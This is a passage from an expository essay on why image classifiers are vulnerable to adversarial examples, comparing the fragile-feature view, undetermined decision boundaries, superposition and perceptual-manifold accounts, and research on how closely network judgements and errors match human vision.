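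They also compared ordinary networks, which could use every feature, with networks they had trained on attacked images to rely mainly on robust features. They tested both kinds of network on normal images and on images degraded by blur, noise, altered contrast and similar faults.

| Images | Ordinary network | Network with mainly robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue, normal | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue, degraded | 24.9% | 45.8% |
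| Retina, normal | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retina, degraded | 27.7% | 60.9% |

The fragile patterns added 10 to 12 points on normal images but took away 21 to 33 on degraded ones. The hospital token had a similar effect, helping on images from the hospital where the network was trained but not on images from other hospitals, where it did harm. On chest X-rays, however, the ordinary network handled degraded images better. Mouton and colleagues used only artificial faults and images of 32 by 32 pixels, so they could not tell how the patterns would affect performance on images from a different hospital.

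### Arousal as a real pattern

Bodily arousal predicts lying among the people polygraph researchers have studied, so the large weight that PolyScore's fitting procedure gave the skin response reflects a real pattern. On this view, a calm liar passes because the program learned to detect arousal, which is correlated with lying but distinct from it.

The difference between a person's reactions to relevant and comparison questions in a polygraph test also fits the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, if the allowed changes are those an examinee can make to his own body. This difference agrees with the label on ordinary examinees, but a guilty man can reverse its sign by biting his tongue during the comparison questions.

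The polygraph differs from the image experiments because people can't see the faint patterns in a photograph, but everyone knows that liars sometimes sweat. People deliberately leave sweating out of the category of lying because someone who lies calmly has still lied. The chest tube is therefore a closer comparison than the fur, since doctors can see the tube but don't count it as the disease.

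## The view that training leaves most of the boundary undetermined

The feature view explains an attack by something in the training data, while a rival view explains it by what the data lack. Training corrects a classifier's labels only on its examples, so the examples fix the decision boundary only where they lie. Real photographs fill a tiny part of the space of possible images, most of which look like static. In the rest of that space, the boundary runs wherever the learning method leaves it. It may pass very close to a photograph even when every photograph is on the correct side.

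A classifier with two inputs shows how this can happen. Suppose the score is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and *x*₂ is zero in every training example. Gradient training changes each weight in proportion to its input, so *w*₂ keeps its random starting value. If training sets *w*₁ to 1 and *w*₂ started at 3, an input with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0 has a score of 1. Lowering *x*₂ by 0.4 brings the score to −0.2 and flips the label, although *x*₂ has nothing to do with the category.

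Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that when a simple neural network's training data lie in a flat slice of the input space, the weights keep their starting values in every direction outside the slice. A single small change in such a direction can then flip the network's labels for many inputs, and the change can be smaller when there are more of these directions. CIFAR-10 comes fairly close to this, since 98 of its 3,072 directions account for 90 percent of the variation between pictures. Smaller starting weights and a penalty on large weights both made the networks more robust. The penalty shrinks the parts of the weights that the training data don't affect.

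The proof assumes that the data doesn't vary at all in some directions, whereas photographs vary at least slightly in every direction. It also requires far more of these directions than neurons. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, the guarantee that a small change flips the label covers only networks with up to about eight hidden neurons.

This view fits the case of face-recognition systems that accepted random lists of numbers well, because those lists resemble nobody's face. It is a poor fit for people who beat a polygraph by biting their tongue, because this produces an innocent-looking chart, and the scoring program has plenty of examples of those.

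### Excess linearity

In an early version of the view, the cause is linearity. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that any linear classifier with enough input dimensions is vulnerable, because small changes that all push the score in the same direction add up. A linear score also keeps rising or falling at the same rate however far an input is from the training examples, so the classifier can apply a label well outside the region where it learned it.

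Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that extra inputs raise the classifier's score on an unaltered picture as well as the effect of the attack, so the ratio between them need not change. They enlarged pictures of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and fitted a linear classifier to each size. To change the classification of 99 percent of the test digits, an attacker had to alter a typical pixel by about 0.16 at both sizes, although the larger pictures had 51 times as many pixels.

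They also built a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every picture is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half. To flip the label of a picture whose right half is black, an attacker has to make that half lighter than mid-grey, and people would agree that the picture has changed class.

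Salvatore and colleagues point out that linearity also can't explain why an attack in many small steps works better than an attack in one step. In a perfectly linear network, the slopes would be the same everywhere, so recalculating them after each step wouldn't improve the attack.

### A tilted boundary

A two-dimensional example illustrates Tanay and Griffin's own explanation. Suppose that pictures of cats lie along the horizontal axis between −3 and −1, pictures of dogs lie between 1 and 3, and no picture is more than 0.01 above or below the axis. A vertical line through zero separates the two groups, and a cat at −2 has to move 2 units to cross it. A line through zero that rises to the right at only 5 degrees also classifies every picture correctly, with the cats above it and the dogs below. But this line passes 0.17 below the cat at −2, so moving that cat straight down by 0.18 changes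 its label to "dog" without bringing it any closer to the dogs.

When images have thousands of values, real pictures hardly vary in many directions, and the boundary can tilt along any of them with little loss of accuracy. Tanay and Griffin calculated a case where the pictures vary 1,000 times less in one direction than in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changed the label of only 0.2 percent of the pictures.

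They found that a linear classifier's boundary tilts when it overfits, because using a direction in which the data vary little can help it get the last few training examples right. A stronger penalty on the weights reduced the tilt. The explanation's main weakness is its reliance on overfitting. Image networks can do well on new pictures and still have a robust accuracy of zero, which is hard to attribute to ordinary overfitting. The mathematics also covers only flat boundaries.

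The faint fur pattern in the earlier example was also a direction in which the pictures varied little, but tilting the boundary along it improved accuracy, and an attack gave the cat the fur of a real dog. In the graph paper example, the tilt doesn't improve accuracy, and an attack moves the cat to a region with no real pictures. The boundary lies close to the data in both cases, so its closeness doesn't settle which view is right.

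In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) looked for the boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image they found the shortest change that flipped the label, then the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and it usually stayed short in random mixtures of these directions too. In an ordinary network, the changes became noticeable to the eye only after about the fiftieth direction. These results rule out an older idea, suggested by the researchers who first reported adversarial examples in neural networks, that wrong labels occupy tiny pockets scattered throughout image space, like the rational numbers among the real numbers.

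The boundary therefore runs close to a photograph in many directions. It can't be a single flat sheet, because moving at right angles to the shortest path would then never reach it. Training on attacked images moved the boundary farther away and flattened it, and the training method mattered much more than the network's design or accuracy. This is consistent with the idea that the learning method decides where the boundary goes, though 50 directions are a small sample of 3,072.

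### Rare errors in 500 dimensions

Other researchers attribute the vulnerability to high dimension combined with a small error rate. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues invented a task with an exact right answer. Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space on one of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to decide which sphere the point is on. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet a gradient search confined to the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

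On a globe, an error region that covers 1 percent of the surface can sit around the North Pole, far from most places. This is impossible on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, because almost the whole surface is close to the equator. Each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of only 1/√500, or about 0.045. A polar cap with 1 percent of the surface therefore begins just 2.33 × 0.045 ≈ 0.10 above the equator, and a typical point is about that far from an error. Any other error region of that size would be even closer on average, because a cap maximizes the average distance. Even for an error rate of one in 10 million, the maximum average distance is only about 0.23.

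A simpler network shows how training can leave such errors in place. Its boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 adjustable coefficients, and it classifies every point correctly only if each coefficient is between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 were outside that range, but the estimated error rate was still only about 10⁻²⁰ because the coefficients that were too high offset those that were too low for almost every point. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the same network on a constant supply of new points, all 500 coefficients ended up in the range and the errors disappeared. In this task, the examples leave the boundary undetermined only when there are too few of them. The errors also occur among legitimate inputs, so an adversarial example need not be unlike the training data.

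Photographs don't spread evenly over a sphere, however, and these results depend on how widely the data spread. One theorem says that adversarial examples are inevitable for any classifier in high enough dimensions, provided each class fills a reasonable share of image space. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They estimated the volume of a box around each class and found that it shrinks exponentially with the number of values per image, *n*. For pictures of vegetable seeds, the average volume was about *e*^(−0.80*n*) at 32 × 32 pixels and *e*^(−2.91*n*) at 96 × 96. For classes this concentrated, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example is negative, so it guarantees nothing.

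Another, simpler reason for doubt is that a theorem about every classifier would also apply to people, who rarely change their label for a photograph after a change they can't see.

Image size does seem to matter in practice. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on the same photographs at different resolutions, and attacks became easier as the resolution rose. At 64 × 64 pixels, attacks on one of the most resistant networks for the seed pictures needed a typical change of about 4 per colour value (on a scale of 0 to 255) to succeed 90 percent of the time. At 400 × 400 pixels, they needed only about 1.7. A linear classifier had shown no such effect on the enlarged digits. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the way photographs are distributed or the design of deep networks.

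### More features than directions

In 2025 two groups looked for the cause inside the network. Networks often have to store more features than they have perpendicular internal directions, so they give features overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. For example, three features in a plane can point at most 120 degrees apart, and at that spacing, raising one by 1 lowers the reading of each of the others by 0.5.

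With more directions, the overlaps can be much smaller, and an ordinary picture activates only a few features, so the errors usually stay small. But an attacker can activate many features at once. If 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.05, raising all of them by 0.1 raises the reading of the target by 0.5. Real pictures almost never contain such a combination, so training rarely corrects the error.

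In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this in a small network where they could control the overlap. They calculated the best possible attack from the overlaps, and a gradient search found changes in almost the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical directions). When the network had as many internal directions as classes, it stored the classes without overlap, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

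Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. With two directions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would affect the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten directions, the correlation was only 0.16. Attacks still succeeded on that network, so they must have exploited something other than overlap between the ten classes. The researchers therefore say that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. The narrowest layer was also unrealistic, since it reduced ordinary accuracy from 89 to 59 percent.

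Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small networks that represented 100 features in 20 directions, more superposition generally made the network more vulnerable, and training on attacked inputs reduced superposition. In a real image network they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that tries to break a network's internal activity down into separate features. It reconstructed the activity of robust networks more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition.

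The remedies seem to conflict. A penalty on large weights helped against both tilting and leftover random weights. But Stevinson and colleagues found that a stronger penalty made networks use fewer internal directions, and that overlap then predicted attacks better, with the correlation rising from 0.14 to 0.79. This correlation measures how well overlap explains an attack, so a network with a high correlation could still be harder to attack.

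### Everything a network accepts as a cat

These versions concern the boundary near the data. Salvatore and colleagues tried in 2026 to measure how much of image space a network assigns to a category altogether. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class *c* as the set of all inputs to which the network gives that class with high confidence:

PM = all *x* in [0, 1]*ᴰ* with *p(c | x)* > 0.9.

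Here *D* is the number of values in an image, and *p(c | x)* is the probability the network assigns to class *c* for image *x*. This region resembles the acceptance region of a biometric gate, but with a confidence threshold.

Nobody can list all these inputs, so Salvatore and colleagues collect samples. They start from an image of pure noise, in which every value is a random number between 0 and 1, and follow the gradient that raises the probability of a class such as "cat". If a value leaves this range, they reset it to the nearest end. They stop once the probability passes 0.9, then repeat the procedure from new noise, up to a million times.

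To count the dimensions of the resulting cloud of points, they mainly use the participation ratio. A standard calculation finds the directions in which the samples vary independently and the variance *λ* in each. The ratio is then

*d* = (*λ*₁ + *λ*₂ + …)² / (*λ*₁² + *λ*₂² + …).

If samples vary in two directions with a variance of 1 in each, the ratio is 2²/2 = 2. If the variances are 9 and 1, the ratio is 10²/82 ≈ 1.2, because nearly all the variation is in one direction. Small variances add little to the ratio, so samples with a variance of 100 in one direction and 0.01 in each of 3,071 others have a ratio of only 1.7, even though they vary in all 3,072 directions.

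| Network and category | Values per image | Participation ratio, images the network accepts | Participation ratio, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network, average class | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small images, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| Standard ImageNet network, nine classes | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size images, "a photo of a bedroom" | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |
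| CLIP, full-size images, a string of random letters | 150,528 | over 135,000 | none exist |

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures, has no fixed classes. It scores how well an image matches a text, so the threshold was a similarity of 0.6. Images that matched the string of random letters "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" were as easy to find as images that matched bedrooms, and all the samples looked like noise.

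A second method compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. It gave at least 500 dimensions for the CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for natural images. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. In their account, the images a network classifies as cats fill so much of image space that every picture of a dog is close to one of them.

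### From dimension to distance

They support the last step with a simplified model in which the set of "cats" is a filled *d*-dimensional ellipsoid in a *D*-dimensional space. The ellipsoid's centre and the image under attack are independent random points in the image space. A random number between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the difference between two such numbers has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/6. The average squared distance between two random points is therefore 1/6 in each direction, or *D*/6 = 512 in total for CIFAR-10.

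The ellipsoid has no thickness in *D* − *d* of the directions. In those directions an attacker can't get any help from its size and has to cover the whole gap to its centre, which adds up to (*D* − *d*)/6. In the other *d* directions the typical gap is √(*d*/6), and the attacker only has to reach the surface. If *R* is the ellipsoid's typical radius (the root mean square of its radii), the expected squared distance is approximately

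(*D* − *d*)/6 + (√(*d*/6) − *R*)²,

where the second term is zero if *R* exceeds √(*d*/6). With *d* = 10 the first term is about 510, and with *d* = 3,060 it is 2.

Salvatore and colleagues simulated ellipsoids with radii between 6 and 30. The squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids with few dimensions to about 50 for those that used all 3,072. Changing every value by 8/255, the usual limit for an attacker, gives a squared distance of only about 3. The model therefore reproduces the trend, but its distances are still too large for real attacks.

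The formula also shows that high dimension alone doesn't make a set close. A tiny ball has all 3,072 dimensions, so its first term is zero, but its radius is close to zero too, so the second term is about 512, the same as for a single point. The distance becomes small only if the set is also large, which the simulation assumes by its choice of radii. Real sets of "cats" need not be ellipsoids, and photographs are not random points.

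### Eighteen networks

If the account is right, robust networks should accept sets of images with fewer dimensions, and those sets should be farther from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from zero to above 70 percent. The participation ratio of these sets fell as robust accuracy rose, even though nobody had trained the networks to lower it. The squared distance from random noise to the set rose from near zero for the highest-dimensional sets to about 600 for the lowest. ImageNet networks showed the same pattern.

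The ratio for the most robust networks was still about 250 on average, compared with about 10 for natural images. It also differed between classes, and samples resembled the intended object only in the classes with the lowest ratios.

| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio of selected classes | What the samples look like |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 (average) | noise |
| 43% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | unrecognisable |
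| 60% | 307 (dog), 289 (horse) | recognisable |
| 71% | 140 (horse), 133 (dog), 80 (deer) | recognisable |

Even in robust networks, the main directions in which the accepted images varied matched those of natural images only slightly better than chance.

A correlation across 18 networks doesn't show that high dimension causes the vulnerability. Training on attacked images, the usual way to make a network robust, could change both the dimension and the vulnerability. Salvatore and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would be to train a network to accept a lower-dimensional set, without using attacked images, and then check whether it had become robust.

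The confidence threshold may also affect the comparison. Standard networks often label test photographs correctly with at least 95 percent confidence, while robust ones do so with 60 to 70 percent. Many ordinary photographs therefore pass a 90 percent threshold on a standard network, but most fail it on a robust one, so the robust network's samples have to be unusually convincing. With CLIP, real photographs typically reach a similarity of only about 0.3 with a simple description, half of what the samples needed, so the threshold excludes all of them.

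### Noise in, noise out

The choice of starting point is a more serious problem. A million images of pure noise, without any network, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 (exactly 3,072 with unlimited samples). The standard CIFAR-10 network's ratio was about 3,060. For ImageNet-sized images, a million noise samples would give about 131,000, and the measured ratio was "over 130,000". The search barely had to change the noise before a standard network became confident, so the samples kept nearly all of the noise's variation.

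Little can therefore be inferred from the number 3,060 about the shape of the set, except that it passes close to almost any noise image. A search that started from plain grey pictures or photographs could return samples with far fewer dimensions from the same network. In a robust network, the search has to travel farther and overwrites more of the noise, which lowers the ratio. Part of the relation between dimension and distance may therefore come from the sampling method.

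The distances are better evidence. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search from natural images instead of noise, with "truck" as the target class. These distances were slightly shorter than the original ones and correlated with them across networks, so the closeness is not specific to noise. But robust accuracy measures nearly the same thing as the distance from a photograph to another class, so a correlation between them is unsurprising.

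The figure of 10 for natural images has a different problem, because it describes the photographs in a collection and not everything that people would accept as a cat. People still see a cat when a photograph has a faint speckle added, and the speckle can vary in all 3,072 directions, so the human set strictly has as many dimensions as the network's. A faint speckle would barely affect the participation ratio, but strong noise around the edges of a picture would affect it, and people would still see a cat if the centre were clear. A fair comparison would count the dimensions of the images that people accept as cats when they label altered photographs and samples from the network.

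A standard network classifies the noise images as cats with at least 90 percent confidence, and no person would agree. The images therefore belong to the disagreement region, whatever its dimension turns out to be.

### The dispute with the feature view

Salvatore and colleagues make two arguments against explaining adversarial examples by fragile but predictive features. One is that accepting a network's reliance on such features gives up on making machine vision work like human vision. That is a reason to dislike the explanation, but it doesn't affect whether the explanation is true. Someone can believe that networks rely on these features and still want to build networks that don't.

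Their other argument is that if fragile features were the whole cause, a robust network would merely ignore certain features, whereas the entire set of images it accepts actually shrinks to far fewer dimensions. A defender of the feature view can reply that ignoring thousands of fragile features would shrink the set in this way. Without faint patterns that raise the score for "cat", a search that starts from noise has to build something larger, such as an outline or an ear. There are fewer ways to do that, and each changes many pixels together, so the images it finds vary in fewer independent directions.

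Two findings support the feature view and are hard for the simplest versions of the rival view to explain. First, an attack made for one network often works on another that started from different random weights. This would rarely happen if the boundary near a photograph depended only on what was left of those random weights, because the two networks would then have different boundaries there. Second, networks trained only on attacked pictures with random labels recognised most real cats, which they could not have learned to do if the attacks contained no information about real cats.

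Superposition could resolve both difficulties. In the small networks of Stevinson and colleagues, only 5 percent of attacks transferred when the input features were independent, but 98 percent did when strong correlations in the data forced every network into nearly the same arrangement of overlaps. The data would then shape even the parts of the boundary that no example reaches. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a network can learn from wrong-looking labels because an attack activates a mixture of features that are useful on real pictures. They thereby accept much of the feature view, and none of their three experiments tests this explanation.

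## The view that the gap is partial and shrinks as models improve

A third view is that the gap between how networks and people classify is partial and closing. The feature view and its rival explain the gap differently, but both treat it as wide. People respond weakly to some of the changes that flip a network's label, and networks that learn better from broader data classify more as people do. If this view is right, ordinary progress should make the disagreement region much smaller, even if nobody works on attacks.

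### A sixteenth of a second

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people photographs for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of random patterns to cut short further visual processing. Participants chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The researchers had altered some photographs to fool ten neural networks, to which they had added a layer that blurs images roughly as the eye does. Each colour value could change by up to 32 on the scale of 0 to 255, four times the usual limit of 8. The changes were visible, but people with more time could still tell what the photograph showed.

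Any visible change might cause mistakes simply by making a picture harder to see. To check for this, the team also added the same change upside down, which leaves its size the same but hardly ever affects a network. Accuracy was lower with the upright change than with the inverted one in 61 of the 91 combinations of a participant and a pair of categories. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same design and number of participants, in which the attack added between 4 and 9 percentage points to the error rate.

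In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, they might see a picture of an aeroplane that had been altered to make a classifier label it "dog", and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the label the attack targeted more often than chance, which poor picture quality can't explain.

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used changes of only 2 to 16. Participants saw two versions of one photograph side by side, such as an omelette altered towards "cat" and the same omelette altered towards "truck", and picked the one that looked more like a cat. In three experiments of this kind, with nearly 400 people each, participants agreed with a network's choice about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

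Even a change of 2 had a measurable effect, with 52 percent of people's choices matching the attack. A network not used to make the changes matched the attack 85.3 percent of the time. If every choice is either a response to the attack or a coin toss, people responded on 4 percent of trials and the network on about 71 percent. People asked to classify a single altered picture made few mistakes, even with changes of 16.

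Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks both pick up subtle statistical patterns in natural images. This amends the feature view more than it refutes it, since people are apparently slightly sensitive to the fragile patterns but rarely use them to choose a label. It also does little to shrink the disagreement region, because *h(x)* is the label people give on careful judgement. Someone who sees a picture for 63 milliseconds is in effect another fallible classifier, whose mistakes overlap slightly with a network's.

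### Guessing the machine's label

Other attacks produce odd patterns that a network confidently classifies as a bagel or a baseball. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked 200 people to guess how a network had labeled each of 48 such images. Given the network's label and a random alternative, they picked the network's label 74 percent of the time. When participants could choose from all 48 labels, 88 percent of them did better than chance.

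Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that the 88 percent figure measures how many people beat chance, not by how much. With 48 labels, someone guessing at random would match the network on an average of one image out of 48. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who matched it on two or more, plus half of those who matched it on exactly one. A random guesser has a 26 percent chance of two or more matches and a 37 percent chance of exactly one, so about 45 percent of random guessers would have been counted as beating chance. The real participants matched the network on an average of 4.9 of the 48 images. Zhou and Firestone got nearly the same result when they asked people what each picture was, and none of the 335 people in the two versions matched the network on even half the images.

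Dujmović and colleagues worked out the average agreement for the other experiments as well.

| Task | Average agreement with the network | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Odd patterns, network's label or a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Odd patterns, network's first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
| Odd patterns, 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Pictures like television static, eight to choose from | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits, nine labels | 16% | 11% |
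| Photographs with one altered corner, two labels | 73% | 50% |
| Altered three-dimensional objects, two labels | 60% | 50% |

Every figure is above chance, so people share something with the network. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that they shared only colour and rough shape. The network labelled one of the images, a glowing orange curve, "volcano". The researchers offered people "volcano" alongside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can involve a glowing orange curve. Over ten images with labels chosen this way, people agreed with the network 28.5 percent of the time, against 25 percent by chance. With four labels picked at random, agreement was 49.8 percent. The network, which had 1,000 labels to choose from, had more than 99 percent confidence in the labels it chose.

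### Bigger networks and human mistakes

The other half of the case is that the gap shrinks as models improve. Two classifiers can both be right about 80 percent of pictures yet fail on different ones. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would be right together or wrong together on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of pictures. Error consistency measures how far the actual figure exceeds this chance level, as a fraction of the largest possible excess. If they are right together or wrong together on 84 percent, error consistency is (84 − 68)/(100 − 68) = 0.5. A value of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures.

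Researchers often measure the gap on 17 sets of pictures that are blurred, noisy or otherwise hard to recognise, which people saw for a fifth of a second. The table combines results from *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) and *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026). For pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, shape bias is the share of decisions that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture.

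| Viewer | Shape bias | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 21% | 0.21 | 56% |
| ViT-L, trained on a larger ImageNet | 42% | 0.21 | 73% |
| CLIP, trained on captioned pictures | 57% | 0.28 | 71% |
| ViT-22B, trained on 4 billion images | 87% | 0.26 | 80% |
| Imagen, an image generator | 99% | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, a larger relative of CLIP | 60% | 0.28 | 78% |
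| OpenCLIP with blurred pictures | 96% | 0.37 | 72% |
| People | 96% | 0.43 | 72% |

Larger networks trained on more data clearly show a stronger shape bias, though Burgert and colleagues' doubts about the texture test apply here too. The measured bias also depends on how many written descriptions are used for each class. CLIP's was 80 percent with one description per class but 57 percent with 80.

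Agreement with human mistakes has grown more slowly. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) reported that the best models already matched or exceeded human accuracy on such pictures. The models still got different pictures wrong than people did, though this difference was narrowing in some cases for models with very large training sets. ViT-22B, the most accurate network in the table, has a lower error consistency than CLIP, partly because a network that makes few mistakes can't share many of people's. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible score on this benchmark is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67 percent, and that this maximum falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100 percent.

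Newer models show the same split. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on 80 filled-in silhouettes that ten people had also classified. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those, led by Claude Opus 4.6, matched the error consistency between one person and another. The median for the other 30 was 78 percent of that level. Supporters of the view can cite the four as a sign that the gap will shrink, but accuracy alone does not explain their result, because several other commercial models were just as accurate and did not share people's mistakes to the same degree.

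Models can also become more accurate while still judging differently from people. According to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), no model could beat people in their twenties and thirties at this task in June 2026, but by July GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could. Yet some of the models tested favoured one answer more strongly than any person did.

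### Classifiers made from image generators

An ordinary classifier needs only enough information to tell its classes apart, which may be why it relies on odd cues, while an image generator has to model the whole picture. Jaini and colleagues turned generators into classifiers to see whether they would classify more like humans. They added noise to a test picture and had the generator remove it while following the description "A bad photo of a dog", then repeated this for every other class. They took as the answer the class whose restored picture came closest to the original. Imagen set records for both shape bias and error consistency when used this way.

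Wolff and colleagues explained Imagen's human-like errors by its first step, which shrinks every picture to 64 × 64 pixels and removes fine detail. They tested OpenCLIP, which is not a generator, on blurred pictures without retraining it. Its error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, above Imagen's 0.31, and its accuracy fell from 78 to 72 percent, the same as people's. The human eye also loses fine detail in so short a glance, so earlier comparisons had given networks information that the people never had.

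The training objective may still affect shape bias. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) describes hybrid networks trained both to classify images and to model them. The networks relied more on shape as training gave more weight to modelling, with shape bias reaching nearly 70 percent.

Blurring is unlikely to stop an attacker who knows about it. A blur is a fixed calculation, so the attacker can compute gradients through it and look for smoother changes that survive. Wolff and colleagues tested agreement on pictures whose distortions were not designed to exploit the network.

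### Teaching a network human judgements

Researchers can also train networks directly to be more human-like. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues trained one network to imitate the choices people make when they see three pictures and pick the odd one out. They then used it as a teacher to retrain several large vision networks. The retrained networks matched human similarity judgements more closely and performed better on unfamiliar kinds of images.

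The 2024 preprint of this work reports that in one setting the retrained networks agreed with the human answers more often than people agreed with one another, which was 89.21 percent of the time. Exceeding human agreement in this way means that a network is good at predicting the majority answer. If 80 percent of people pick the dog as the odd one out and 20 percent pick the cat, two people chosen at random agree 68 percent of the time, but a network that always picks the dog agrees with a random person 80 percent of the time. That 80 percent is the noise ceiling, the best agreement possible given how much people disagree. The researchers here scored answers against the majority, and by that measure the network in the example would get 100 percent.

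The retraining helped less with fine distinctions than with broad ones. It also changes how a network relates ordinary pictures of objects to one another, but attackers can use other kinds of pictures.

### Do capable models end up alike?

A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers it computes internally for that input. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that representations become more alike as models become more capable, even when the models differ in design or one learns from text and another from images. They suggest this happens because the models are all modelling the same world. If human brains model it too, capable networks should end up with representations close to people's.

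Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that the internal dimensions shared by very different kinds of networks were also the ones that best matched activity in human brains. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of these dimensions barely affected its similarity to the brain. A network can therefore have many other dimensions that contribute almost nothing to that similarity, and an attacker can use any of them.

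The amount of convergence found between networks depends on how it is measured. One method checks whether pictures have the same nearest neighbours in both networks, and another compares the overall arrangement of the pictures. Researchers may compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, but two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so larger models are more likely to get a high score by chance. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this sort of inflation. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the similarity between nearest neighbours still grew with model size, but the growth in overall similarity largely disappeared.

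That may not settle the question, because Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the way the correction treats the best match over layers can itself remove the growth. They regard overall convergence as an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but adds that there is no consensus on what the models converge to.

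Some of the similarity does not come from learning about the world. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights scored 0.864 on a common measure of similarity, while trained ones scored only 0.612. The trained models were most alike in how they processed their inputs, and this similarity did not extend to their reasoning. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical version of this worry, that some of the apparent agreement may be spurious correlation.

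Even if networks fully converged with one another, they might not converge on human categories. They can also converge by learning the same fragile patterns, which is partly why attacks transfer from one network to another. *MAME*, which used human feedback to search for different images that look the same, found that people and networks matched in high-level features but not in low-level processing, where small changes to pixels have their first effect.

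### Where a duck becomes a rabbit

In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) compared human and machine boundaries on the same pictures. They used an image generator to make 300 pictures from mixtures of the descriptions "a duck" and "a rabbit", with the share of rabbit ranging from 30 to 70 percent. Many of the pictures were hybrids of the two animals. Nineteen people saw each picture for half a second and chose between "duck" and "rabbit". The researchers also compared the probabilities that eight classifiers trained on ImageNet assigned to the duck and rabbit labels.

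They then fitted an S-shaped curve to each viewer's answers. The viewer's boundary is the mixture at which the curve reaches 50% "rabbit" answers, and the curve's slope at that point shows how sharply the answers change. The table gives results for people and five of the classifiers at one of the generator's six settings.

| Viewer | Share of rabbit at the boundary | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48.0% | 6.4 |
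| ViT-B/16 | 45.5% | 8.5 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 43.2% | 8.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 41.9% | 7.9 |
| AlexNet | 41.8% | 7.2 |
| CORnet-S, modelled on the visual cortex | 39.9% | 7.2 |

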